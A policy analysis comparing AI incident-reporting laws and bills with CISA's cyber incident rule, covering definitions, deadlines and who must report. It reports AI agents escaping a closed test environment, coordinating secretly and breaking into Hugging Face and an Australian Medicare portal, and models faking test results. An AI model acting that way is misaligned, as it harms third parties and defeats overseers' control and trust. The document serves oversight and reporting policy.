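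The slides list three pitfalls, two of which are directly relevant to the laws above. One is a sharing arrangement that accidentally triggers a duty to report. If an engineer describes a worrying event to colleagues at other companies, a regulator might later treat that message as proof that the developer had a reasonable belief, and count the 72 hours from then. Lawyers who foresaw this would tell engineers not to discuss such events with other companies.

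Another pitfall is a deadline too short for thorough analysis. The state laws require so little information that writing the report should take minutes, but deciding whether an event qualifies could take much longer. The remaining pitfall is assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

The White House worked with selected companies to develop its own framework for overseeing powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* reported in September 2026 that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before their release. Outsiders can't check this account because the administration has not published the framework and Axios relied on unnamed people familiar with it. It is also unclear from the article whether companies might report in confidence. A White House official told Axios only that work on implementing the framework was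 continuing. Axios noted that Congress had passed no law on how to report AI incidents or what counts as one.

### Align early, or let the states experiment first?

The Cyber Incident Reporting Council started with dozens of duties that officials had written separately. The AI laws, by contrast, are few and recent, and their drafters copied from one another. DLA Piper describes the June federal draft as borrowing heavily from the California and New York laws. As a result, three legislatures arrived at a common definition in under ten months, while federal cyber agencies still don't have one.

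This makes early alignment easy, but it also weakens the usual reason for it, which is to reduce duplicate paperwork, because one page can satisfy three states. The rules also apply to probably a few dozen companies at most, far fewer than CIRCIA would cover. A federal channel would save those companies some work, but it is hard to argue that they badly need the relief.

The better arguments for moving early are that state requirements may diverge and become entrenched. New York's office can start adding requirements in January, and Illinois will design its own form. Other states may write their own laws, and they don't have to keep the shared definition. Compliance staff would have to learn each change. Once an agency has written rules and hired people to run them, it has reasons to defend them.

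States may also be less able to use the reports because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, they often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security risks. A report that stays in a state office with limited authority takes up the developer's time and does little for the public. This seems to me the strongest argument on the federal side, although it supports sending reports to a federal office more than it supports abolishing the state duties.

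The Hugging Face breach offers one argument for waiting to set a national definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm to people or property on a scale the breach did not reach, and the fourth has several contested conditions. If Congress had adopted the states' definition in the spring of 2026, it would have extended that gap to the whole country. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is broader and would cover theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. If the state and federal drafters had all agreed on the same definition a year earlier, the broader version might never have been written.

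Supporters of state experiments can also argue that nobody yet knows which reports will be useful. Arnold and Llerena expect the right scope to change as people learn more, and want regulators to have limited authority to adjust it.

Comparing the current state laws will reveal little about which reporting rules work best. They all use the same definition of an incident, so the comparison can't show whether a wider one would work better. Their deadlines differ, with 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but they apply largely to the same companies. A developer that has already reported to New York has little reason to delay sending the same report to California. California may therefore also receive reports within 72 hours, and no one will learn whether 15 days would have produced more accurate ones.

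Comparing the states might reveal more about who should receive reports, including whether an emergency management office or a financial regulator asks better questions, and whether Illinois's audits uncover incidents that developers failed to report. Evidence on either will come slowly, since the first Illinois summary is not due until January 2029. The summaries will also be anonymized, and some may contain very little because the definition of an incident is so narrow.

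The three-year expiry in the June draft was one attempt at a compromise. It would have set national rules and then forced Congress to revisit them. CIRCIA's history suggests that three years is too short if the duty depends on a long rulemaking. A three-year limit on CIRCIA, counted from its signing, would have run out in March 2025, before any mandatory reports were made. Such a limit would work better for a law that took effect quickly and had its main terms in the statute.

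It makes sense to align the rules early where the drafters already agree or nearly agree, such as on the basic contents of a report and a 72-hour deadline triggered by reasonable belief. The list of reportable events should stay easier to change. This work could begin without an act of Congress, because California and New York can each let developers meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois has a similar provision, but it is harder to satisfy because the federal standard would also have to require outside audits.

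## Deciding which events must be reported

Staff who discover that something has gone wrong need a test for deciding, from the few facts they have, whether the law requires a report. The test should be broad enough that officials don't learn about serious events from the news, but not so broad that they receive reports they can't use. CISA has been working on such a test for cyberattacks since 2022.

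### CISA's test for cyber incidents

In its proposed rule, CISA would count a cyber incident as "substantial", and therefore reportable, if it leads to any one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that outsiders can see information they shouldn't, someone has altered or destroyed it, or its owner can't use it
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations, such as a greater chance that a chemical plant will release something hazardous
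- a disruption of the company's ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorized access to the company's systems or nonpublic information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

A company must report any intrusion that comes through a supplier, however minor it seems. One compromised supplier can expose thousands of customers, each of which may see only a small problem, and CISA needs all their reports to judge the scale. The company has to report an intrusion through a flaw in its own code only if one of the other results follows.

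Those other results are matters of degree, so CISA gives examples. An attack that keeps customers from using a service for an extended period would probably count. A public website going down for a few minutes usually wouldn't, unless the website is the service, as with webmail. One stolen password wouldn't count if a second login check makes it useless, but even brief access to administrators' credentials could.

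The company must report if it reasonably believes that someone may have caused the damage without authority. It doesn't need to know how the attackers got in, or be certain that there were any. Congress told CISA to consider how sophisticated or novel an attack was, but CISA decided to leave this out of the test, partly because the company and CISA might not know it when the report is due.

However, one of the four results must actually have occurred. A company would not have to report a failed break-in or malicious software that its antivirus program caught. CISA acknowledges that some other regulators collect reports of imminent harm and newly found vulnerabilities, and that there are good policy reasons for doing so. But it reads CIRCIA as ruling this out, because Congress set minimum conditions for a reportable incident, which CISA can tighten but not loosen. Near misses, events that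 could easily have caused serious harm but didn't, will therefore stay outside mandatory reporting unless Congress amends the law.

The proposal also has three exclusions, including one for lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant. Another applies when attackers threaten to disrupt systems but never do, although a company that pays them must still report the payment.

The remaining exclusion covers incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner. The usual example is a penetration test, in which a company asks experts to try to break into its systems. If the test accidentally shuts those systems down, the company does not have to report it. CISA would also exclude incidents in which a cloud provider's test of its own systems cuts off its customers.

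### The objection that CISA would receive too many reports

Warnings that CISA would receive too many reports continued after it published this definition, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA planned town halls for spring 2026 to gather more input, and its list of topics included which incidents should count as substantial, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Announces Town Halls to Gather Input on CIRCIA Proposed Rule* (2026). In a later notice, CISA (2026) gave revised dates in June and described the meetings as a limited chance to comment on the proposal's scope and burden.

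About 250 people attended the 15 June session and about a dozen spoke, including representatives of local government and the health, automotive and construction industries (Bloomberg Government, *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule*, 2026). *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that several participants across the meetings argued that the test would lead companies to report too much and bury CISA in low-value information. The proposal covers a company's less important systems as well as its critical ones, so a power company might have to report a large theft of personnel files even if its electricity supply was never at risk.

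CISA did not commit to changing the test, but officials repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording and objective criteria. Both are hard to write for so many industries. A cutoff of four hours' downtime, for example, would be easy to apply, but four hours matters much more in an emergency room than in a car parts warehouse.

CISA has reasonable arguments for a broad test. If companies had to report only attacks on critical systems, each would first have to decide which of its systems were critical. If they had to report only new techniques, CISA might not notice when attackers returned to an old one. This happens often enough that the agency routinely adds older flaws to its public list of vulnerabilities under attack. Acting director Nick Andersen has said that the rule will support a national early warning capability, according to Paubox's *Industry Groups Push CISA to Narrow Cyber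 Incident Reporting Rule* (2026). To provide early warning, CISA needs reports of attacks before anyone knows which ones matter.

These arguments explain why CISA wants many kinds of report, but they aren't evidence that it could use them all well. Much of the problem may also come from vague wording. A cautious lawyer who isn't sure what "substantial" means will report almost everything, while one who fears publicity can decide that a six-hour outage was minor. Some companies can therefore report too much and others too little. Clearer examples might help with both problems, whereas a narrower test would reduce only the over-reporting.

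CISA has acknowledged the requests for clearer definitions and said it was considering them, according to MeriTalk. In June, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CIRCIA still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. She warned that "critical safety incident", the equivalent term in AI laws, could provoke an equally long dispute. In her view, the definition determines whether officials hear about real events or receive "noise or nothing".

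### Three definitions of a reportable AI incident

Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require actual harm. Two of these, loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model), count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials would probably hear about harm on that scale without a reporting law.

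The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, keeps these four kinds of incident but drops the harm requirement for two of them. Developers would have to report whenever someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorization. They would also have to report any loss of control, although the bill's list of definitions doesn't explain that term. Khan notes that experts have no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, which will make it harder for developers to know when they must report.

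Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, another U.S. House of Representatives bill, has a much longer list. It would cover:

- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems
- unauthorized access to weights, theft of them, attempts at theft with a credible prospect of success, and signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out without permission
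- capabilities that could materially help people carry out serious cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety
- near misses involving any of these
- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation

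Dangerous capabilities are hard to report as incidents because they often have no clear date. A model's ability to help with cyberattacks might improve gradually over months and show up in several tests. The FRONTIER Act has a mechanism that seems better suited to this, since large developers would normally send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

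All three definitions make some allowance for testing. Developers try to get models to deceive them or break rules so they can find such behavior before customers do. If the law required a report every time a test produced such behavior, developers might run fewer tests. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act therefore exclude deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Moran's exclusion is harder to satisfy. It applies to the bill's provision on evading oversight, and only if the behavior arose solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production deployment, and the behavior did not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. Developers run many of these tests to learn how a model will behave after release, so they may not know whether the last condition is met.

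### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had switched off safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the AI agents to a closed environment without internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without human instruction. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own agents were responsible.

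OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dated the attack to 11–13 July and explained that the company had traced it to its agents on 20 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its own investigation the same day. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

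Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether that law required the breach to be reported. Their doubt concerns its provision on deception, since the breach caused no physical injury and limited financial harm.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

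METR found that the agents communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, which makes it clearer that they got around OpenAI's controls. This doesn't prove deception, because agents can use an unapproved message board without concealing it. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This weakens the argument that they planned to pass off stolen answers as their own work, but an agent that understands the scorer could use that knowledge to earn a misleadingly high score.

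Arnold and Llerena found it easier to argue that the evaluation was not designed to elicit the behavior. OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The August findings strengthen their argument, since a test of hacking skills would not normally be designed to elicit coordination among hundreds of supposedly isolated agents.

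They considered the remaining requirement, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Most improvements in AI capabilities could make an accident more serious, and this breach fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The August reports make the risk look greater. Hundreds of agents worked together on an attack, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until a week after it ended. A careful lawyer with those facts might well advise OpenAI to report. But the agents' coordination doesn't show how likely a much larger disaster is, and the law gives little guidance on how much added risk is "material".

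The public also didn't learn these facts for six weeks. Arnold and Llerena's strongest criticism is that a company has to answer difficult questions about deception and risk before it knows whether to report, even though reporting is meant to help answer them. CISA recognized a similar problem when it declined to make reporting depend on how sophisticated an attack was.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report a loss of control, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and didn't know they were attacking another company. The bill doesn't exclude a loss of control that happens during an evaluation. But it doesn't define the term "loss of control", so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control if it was able to shut the agents down at any time.

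Moran's bill would cover the breach more clearly, since the agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems. OpenAI might claim the exclusion for evaluations because it was testing the models' ability to hack, but it had designed the test to elicit attacks only inside a closed environment. The bill's provision on dangerous cyber capabilities has no exclusion for evaluations, so OpenAI might have owed a report even if the agents had never escaped.

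CIRCIA would make Hugging Face responsible for reporting the break-in, if the final rule covers the company. The break-in would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, depending on what the agents reached and how long they had access. OpenAI would have to report to CISA only if it was also a covered entity and its own systems had suffered a substantial incident. In its first report, Hugging Face might have been able to tell CISA that an AI agent had attacked it, but probably not whose agent it was or what had gone wrong in the test. Officials would need a report from OpenAI to learn those details.

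The breach also shows the risk of copying CIRCIA's exclusion for authorized tests into an AI law. OpenAI had authorized the test on its own systems. In CISA's example, a cloud provider's test cuts off its customers and nobody has to report. Hugging Face's situation is different because it never agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its systems, but the law would need to state that difference.

Limiting reports to models already on the market would be another mistake. OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework, which Khan reviewed in June, called for reports of incidents involving "deployed models". The breach happened a month later, during internal testing, so a law with that wording might not have covered it.

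### Stolen weights, near misses and cheating on tests

The table compares the definitions on the Hugging Face breach and three hypothetical events. It assumes that each law covers the company involved.

| Event | CISA's proposed rule | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents escape a test and break into Hugging Face | Probably, by Hugging Face | Arguably not | Probably | Probably |
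| Intruders copy a model's weights, but nobody gets hurt | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| A developer leaves weights exposed online for nine days and finds no sign of access | No | No | No | Probably |
| A model fakes a result in an ordinary coding test | No | No | No | Apparently yes |

The clearest gap in the state laws is that a developer doesn't have to tell the state about stolen model weights unless the theft causes death or injury. Thieves who have a copy can try to remove the model's safeguards and run it on their own computers, and the developer has no reliable way to get it back. By the time someone is hurt or killed, it may be too late to stop the thieves, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

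The FRONTIER Act closes this gap but has no threshold for minor cases. Read literally, it would require a report if an engineer opened a file of model weights without the right permission and then closed it, because that is unauthorized access. A qualifier like CISA's "substantial" would help, perhaps by limiting reports to cases in which someone could have copied a usable part of the model.

In the exposed-weights example, the developer finds and corrects a configuration error. According to its records, nobody found the files, so there was no attempted theft to report. CISA's test excludes the event because nothing was lost. But other developers may have made the same error, and a warning could help them find it before their weights are stolen.

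Moran's bill would cover this event if theft had been reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. The bill defines a near miss as an event that the developer avoided only because of circumstances unrelated to its own safeguards, such as a third party's conduct, a user's lack of skill or of bad intent, or luck. If the developer's access controls had kept outsiders away from the weights, the event would not be a near miss.

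This keeps the number of reports down, but it leaves out some useful ones. Suppose four safeguards fail and the fifth stops a theft. Other developers would benefit from knowing about the four failures, but the near-miss provision doesn't cover them because the fifth safeguard worked. The definition also gives the developer a reason to credit its safeguards whenever the facts are unclear, because otherwise it would have to tell the government that it was lucky.

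A definition of reportable events can be too broad. Arnold and Llerena describe a METR report that found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. Moran's bill covers attempts to deceive evaluators, and its exclusion wouldn't apply here because a test of coding skill isn't designed to elicit cheating. A large developer might have to send the government detailed reports of the same behavior every week. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act avoid this by covering deception only when it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

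### How broad the definition should be

Receiving too many reports is a stronger concern for CIRCIA than for an AI law, which would cover far fewer companies. A small office could read several short reports a week from each of them. The larger danger is that developers would stop looking closely for problems if each one they found meant more paperwork. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment that the law doesn't require companies to carry out properly.

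When an AI incident goes unreported, it is also harder to learn about it from another source. If one hospital fails to report an attack, CISA may still learn about the attackers from their other victims. When a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, there may be no other victim. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and made it public, but if the agents had attacked only OpenAI's computers, people outside the company might never have learned of the escape.

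For these reasons, a somewhat broad definition seems better for AI if the first report is short. Arnold and Llerena suggest a wide definition for brief reports and a narrower one for disclosures that take more work. The Hugging Face breach would then have required at least a brief notice, and officials could have asked OpenAI for details later.

The definition should also depend on facts that staff can check quickly. For example, it could require a developer to report whenever its model enters another organization's systems without permission or an outsider gains access to the model's weights. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and the stolen weights without anyone having to decide whether a model was deceptive. It would leave out the faked screenshot. Near misses would still need their own provision, because the event that triggers a report never happened.

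No definition can do much to capture incidents involving models whose weights the developer has published because, as Khan points out, a developer can't observe what happens to a model once anyone can download and run it. The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public report incidents, which might help, although they would first have to recognize that they had seen one.

### Whether to put the definition in the statute or a regulation

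Congress left CISA to write most of CIRCIA's definition of a reportable incident, and disputes over scope have contributed to the rule's delay. California put its definition in the statute and had a working law within months, but the Hugging Face breach exposed a gap that the legislature may have to close by amending the statute.

During the delay, CISA gathered comments from many industries and published lists of incidents that would and wouldn't count. This work was useful because legislators rarely have time to write guidance that detailed, and an agency can revise examples as technology changes. But companies had no duty to report in the meantime.

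The two federal AI bills give regulators different powers over which incidents must be reported. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of incident in the statute. Its rulemaking section gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security power over matters such as the format of reports, but no explicit power to add or remove kinds of incident. Moran's bill lets the Secretary of Commerce add new kinds by regulation but doesn't provide for removing any. CISA, by contrast, can narrow CIRCIA's definition but can't widen it beyond the conditions Congress set.

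An AI regulator would probably need to add some reportable events and remove others over time. Developers will discover kinds of failure that no legislator thought of, and some behavior that seems alarming now will become too familiar to be worth reporting. Congress could put a short list in the statute, covering at least stolen model weights and a model's unauthorized entry into other organizations' systems, and make it binding as soon as the reporting office opens. The agency could have authority to add or remove other events and to publish examples. Developers would have a working definition from the start, even if the agency took years to settle the rest.

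## Deciding who reports and how fast

After defining a reportable event, lawmakers must decide which organizations have to report it and how quickly. CISA proposed to cover a very large number of organizations, whereas the AI laws and bills cover very few.

### How CISA reached 316,000 organizations

CIRCIA applies to 16 critical infrastructure sectors but leaves CISA to choose which organizations within them must report. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title requires CISA to consider how much harm an attack on an organization could do to the country, how likely attackers are to target it, and whether breaking into it would help them disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA turned these considerations into a size test and a set of sector tests. An organization in one of the 16 sectors has to report if it meets the size test or any of the sector tests.

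The size test covers any organization too large to count as a small business. The Small Business Administration sets a separate limit for each industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*, these limits range from 100 to 1,500 employees or from $2.5 million to $47 million in annual revenue, depending on the industry. The sectors are so broad that, in National Law Review's view, most companies operate in at least one.

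The sector tests add smaller organizations that CISA considers high-risk. Data Protection Report lists critical access hospitals in rural areas, nuclear facilities and large school districts as examples. School districts are covered even though Congress barred CISA from enforcing the reporting duty against state and local governments. According to Federal News Network, another test covers any company that provides information technology to the federal government. A small software company with one federal contract would therefore have to report. Commercial facilities, dams, and food and agriculture have no sector test, so a small dam operator would not have to report.

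The sector tests probably bring in most of the covered organizations. CISA estimated that 310,855 of the 316,244 covered organizations, or 98 percent, would be small by the federal definition, which also includes nonprofits and towns with fewer than 50,000 people. Dropping the size test would have cut the proposal's estimated cost by only about 11 percent. These figures are rough because CISA has no complete list of the organizations the proposal would cover and worked from industry codes.

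Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* warned that some "non-obvious entities" may turn out to be critical infrastructure. CISA has said it will publish reference materials on coverage, but only alongside the final rule.

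The small number of reports CISA expects helps explain the complaints. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA expects 210,525 reports over 11 years, or about 19,000 a year, including supplemental reports and repeat reports from the same organization. At least a third of the covered organizations would therefore file nothing in that time, but all of them would have to find out whether the rule applies to them and prepare to comply.

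CISA considered covering every organization in the 16 sectors, which would have cost more than 17 times as much. Its size test is also easy to apply, since most companies know how many people they employ. But headcount is a poor guide to how much damage an attack would do. A large hotel chain would have to report, while a ten-person company whose software runs in hundreds of private clinics might not.

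### The much smaller group of AI developers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports and a public report on each new model |
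| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | The above, plus a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

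Incident reporting begins in the lowest tier, so a startup with no revenue would have the same duty to report as the largest companies. This makes sense because a model can escape from a startup's test environment as easily as from anyone else's.

The threshold has two weaknesses. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law. The bill also adds the computing used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to that used in the original training run. It's unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's published model would have to count the computing used to build it. If so, the bill could cover far more companies than the handful that build frontier models from scratch.

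Representative Moran's bill, also in the U.S. House, would let the Secretary of Commerce set thresholds based on what a model can do. It expressly covers companies that modify a model enough to bring it over a threshold. Capability thresholds are closer to what the law is meant to measure, but developers would need to test their models to find out whether they had to report.

Reduced paperwork can't justify harmonization when so few companies are involved. Suppose 30 developers each had one reportable incident a month and reported it to five offices. They would make 1,800 filings a year, and a single channel would remove 1,440 of them. Even if each filing took a full working day, the saving would equal about six full-time employees across the industry.

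Part of the burden argument still holds, because the engineers who can explain what a model did are often also the ones trying to contain it. Calls from five offices would be especially hard on a startup. A single channel could prevent those calls if the other offices agreed to send their questions through it.

### Reports from the victim and from the source

CIRCIA places the duty to report on the organization that "experiences" the incident. The AI laws usually place it on the company whose model caused or nearly caused the harm. The main exception is theft of model weights, where the developer is the victim.

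A victim has some reasons to report, since CISA may be able to help and its proposed form includes a place to ask for assistance. A developer that reports its own model's behavior gets less in return and may be giving evidence against itself. It therefore has more reason to keep investigating until the event looks minor, or to decide that the event doesn't meet the definition. Fear that someone else will reveal the event first gives the developer a reason to report, but only if someone else knows about it.

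The victim and the developer also know different things. The victim can see which systems the intruder reached and what stopped working, while the developer knows which model was involved, what instructions it had, which safeguards were off and whether other copies are still running. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

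In an Australian case, the developer knew about a breach before the victim did. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's data. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Australian security agencies didn't detect the breach before OpenAI disclosed it. A rule like CIRCIA's would have produced no report until then, because the victim had nothing to report.

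Outsiders may notice an incident before either company does. CIRCIA lets anyone report voluntarily. The public could also report under the FRONTIER Act, but the Under Secretary must review each report from a developer and only "may" review one from the public. Hugging Face would probably have counted as a member of the public in July, when it was the only company that had noticed the attack. It would be better to require a review whenever an organization says an AI agent has broken into its systems.

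Reporting by the source creates another problem, which doesn't arise under CIRCIA because the victim files the report. Neither of the two House bills requires a developer to notify an organization harmed by its model. A developer could report to the Commerce Department on time while the victim remained unaware, and the victim could be a foreign government with no access to the department's reports. A national AI law should probably require developers to directly notify any victim they can identify.

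One event can create both kinds of duty. Most frontier developers would probably be covered entities under CISA's proposal, because of their size or because they sell technology to federal agencies, so they could have to report a theft of model weights to both CISA and Commerce. If a developer's agents broke into a hospital, the hospital would report to CISA and the developer to Commerce. Each report would cover only part of the incident, so officials would need some way to match them. CISA has suggested letting companies check a box to link a report to a known attack campaign, and an AI reporting form could do something similar.

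### What starts the clock

Reporting laws use four main triggers:

- **Occurrence.** The clock starts when the event happens. This works for ransom payments because a company knows when it pays. It works badly for events that nobody notices. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 14 July, six days before OpenAI knew of its role.
- **Discovery.** The clock starts when the company finds out, as in California. The difficulty is deciding how much it must have found out. An engineer may see a strange log entry a week before anyone understands it.
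- **Reasonable belief.** The clock starts once the evidence supports a sensible conclusion that an incident has occurred, even if the company is not yet certain. CIRCIA, Illinois and both House bills use versions of this trigger.
- **Confirmed determination.** The clock starts when the company formally reaches a conclusion, as with the federal rule on telling investors about cyberattacks. This should produce the fewest false alarms, but it gives the company the most control over its own deadline.

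New York combines the last two, and its clock starts with whichever comes first.

CIRCIA's reporting clock starts when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, which suggests that somebody there must actually hold the belief. The FRONTIER Act's clock starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". That wording is safer when a company is reporting on its own product, because the developer can't postpone the deadline by declining to draw a conclusion from, for example, logs on an engineer's screen that plainly show an agent inside another company's network.

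A developer can still avoid learning the facts by investigating slowly. A law could require developers to look into any credible warning, including one from the apparent victim, without unreasonable delay.

Officials also need to know when the reporting period began. CISA proposes to ask companies for both the date they detected an incident and the date it began. Moran's bill requires the date or approximate period of discovery. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date of the incident, although the Under Secretary could ask for more by regulation. If a report on the Medicare breach gave only the date of the incident, 18 June, officials could not tell whether OpenAI had reported it two days or two months after finding out.

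### Three days, seven days or fifteen

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July 2026. The table shows when a report would have been due under each law or bill, assuming that it applied, that the breach counted as a reportable incident, and that the facts known that day were enough to start the reporting period. It is doubtful that the breach counted under California's law.

| Law or bill | Status on 20 July 2026 | Time allowed | Deadline |
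|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois laws | Signed but not in force until 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(h) | Not yet introduced | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, not law | 7 days | 27 July |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 4 August |

Only the California deadline could have bound OpenAI. The company publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, before any of these dates, though a public statement is not the same as a report to the responsible office.

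If CIRCIA's final rule had been in force and covered Hugging Face, the company would have had its own reporting deadline. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, so it must have believed by then that an attack had occurred, and its report would have been due by 19 July at the latest. CISA could have had Hugging Face's account a day before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

The bills also treat emergencies differently. The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour deadline applies only to an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If an AI agent were still moving through another company's network but threatened only its data, the developer would have the ordinary 72 hours. Moran's bill requires faster reporting of any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm", which would fit that case better. CIRCIA has no faster deadline for dangerous incidents and bars CISA from adding one.

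A 15-day deadline would not have removed the risk of inaccurate reporting in July, though accuracy is the usual argument for allowing more time. A developer may have to read through the logs of hundreds of agents, and an early report could name the wrong model or exaggerate what happened. Officials might then warn people about a threat that doesn't exist. But OpenAI published its technical report on the breach on 26 August, 37 days after it traced the attack. If a full account takes that long, a 15-day deadline would delay the first report and still leave it incomplete.

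### What the delay in the Medicare case cost

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August while reviewing its records after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). ITPro reported that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

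The exact August date isn't public, but even if OpenAI learned of the breach on 31 August, the email would have missed both a 72-hour deadline (3 September) and a 7-day deadline (7 September). It could have met a 15-day deadline if OpenAI had learned of the breach on or after 26 August. None of the American laws would have required notice to Australia, so this compares only the lengths of their deadlines. Still, the notice might have been on time under a 15-day limit, even though the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it took "way too long".

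OpenAI knew about the break-in at least ten days before the portal's owner did. The notice included the vulnerability the agent had used, and the government has since closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Officials could have done this sooner with an earlier warning. There is no sign that anyone else exploited the flaw in the meantime, and the government described the information as not particularly sensitive. The delay could have mattered a great deal if the portal had held patient records.

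The delay also damaged trust in OpenAI. Australia set up a task force that will consider whether the breach was a crime. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologize to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. The email came 84 days after the breach, and OpenAI didn't know about the breach for at least 44 of those days. Better monitoring during tests would have saved more time than any deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident or believes one has happened. But a report on one incident can prompt a search for others, as happened here, so faster reporting may also improve detection.

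### A short notice, then the full account

Staged reporting avoids much of the conflict between speed and accuracy. Under CISA's proposal, for example, the agency would ask for a lot in the first report, including the attackers' methods and copies of any malicious software, but a company could generally answer "unknown at this time" if it did so in good faith. The company would have to supply the missing information later if it can be found. CISA also says a company shouldn't hold back updates until it has answered every question.

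The AI bills adopt parts of this arrangement. Moran's bill requires supplemental reports and only the information the developer has at the time, but it also requires a "detailed description" within seven days, which may lead lawyers to take all seven. The FRONTIER Act requires very little in the first report, which suits a 72-hour deadline. But, like the state laws, it lets developers amend a report without clearly requiring them to.

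A better version would keep the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours and its trigger, but ask for a first notice of perhaps half a page. The notice would name the model, describe what the developer thinks happened, say whether the danger is continuing, list any known victims, and give the phone number of someone who can answer questions. The phone number is easy to overlook, but officials may need it to understand what happened. The Australian government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing, almost two weeks after the email.

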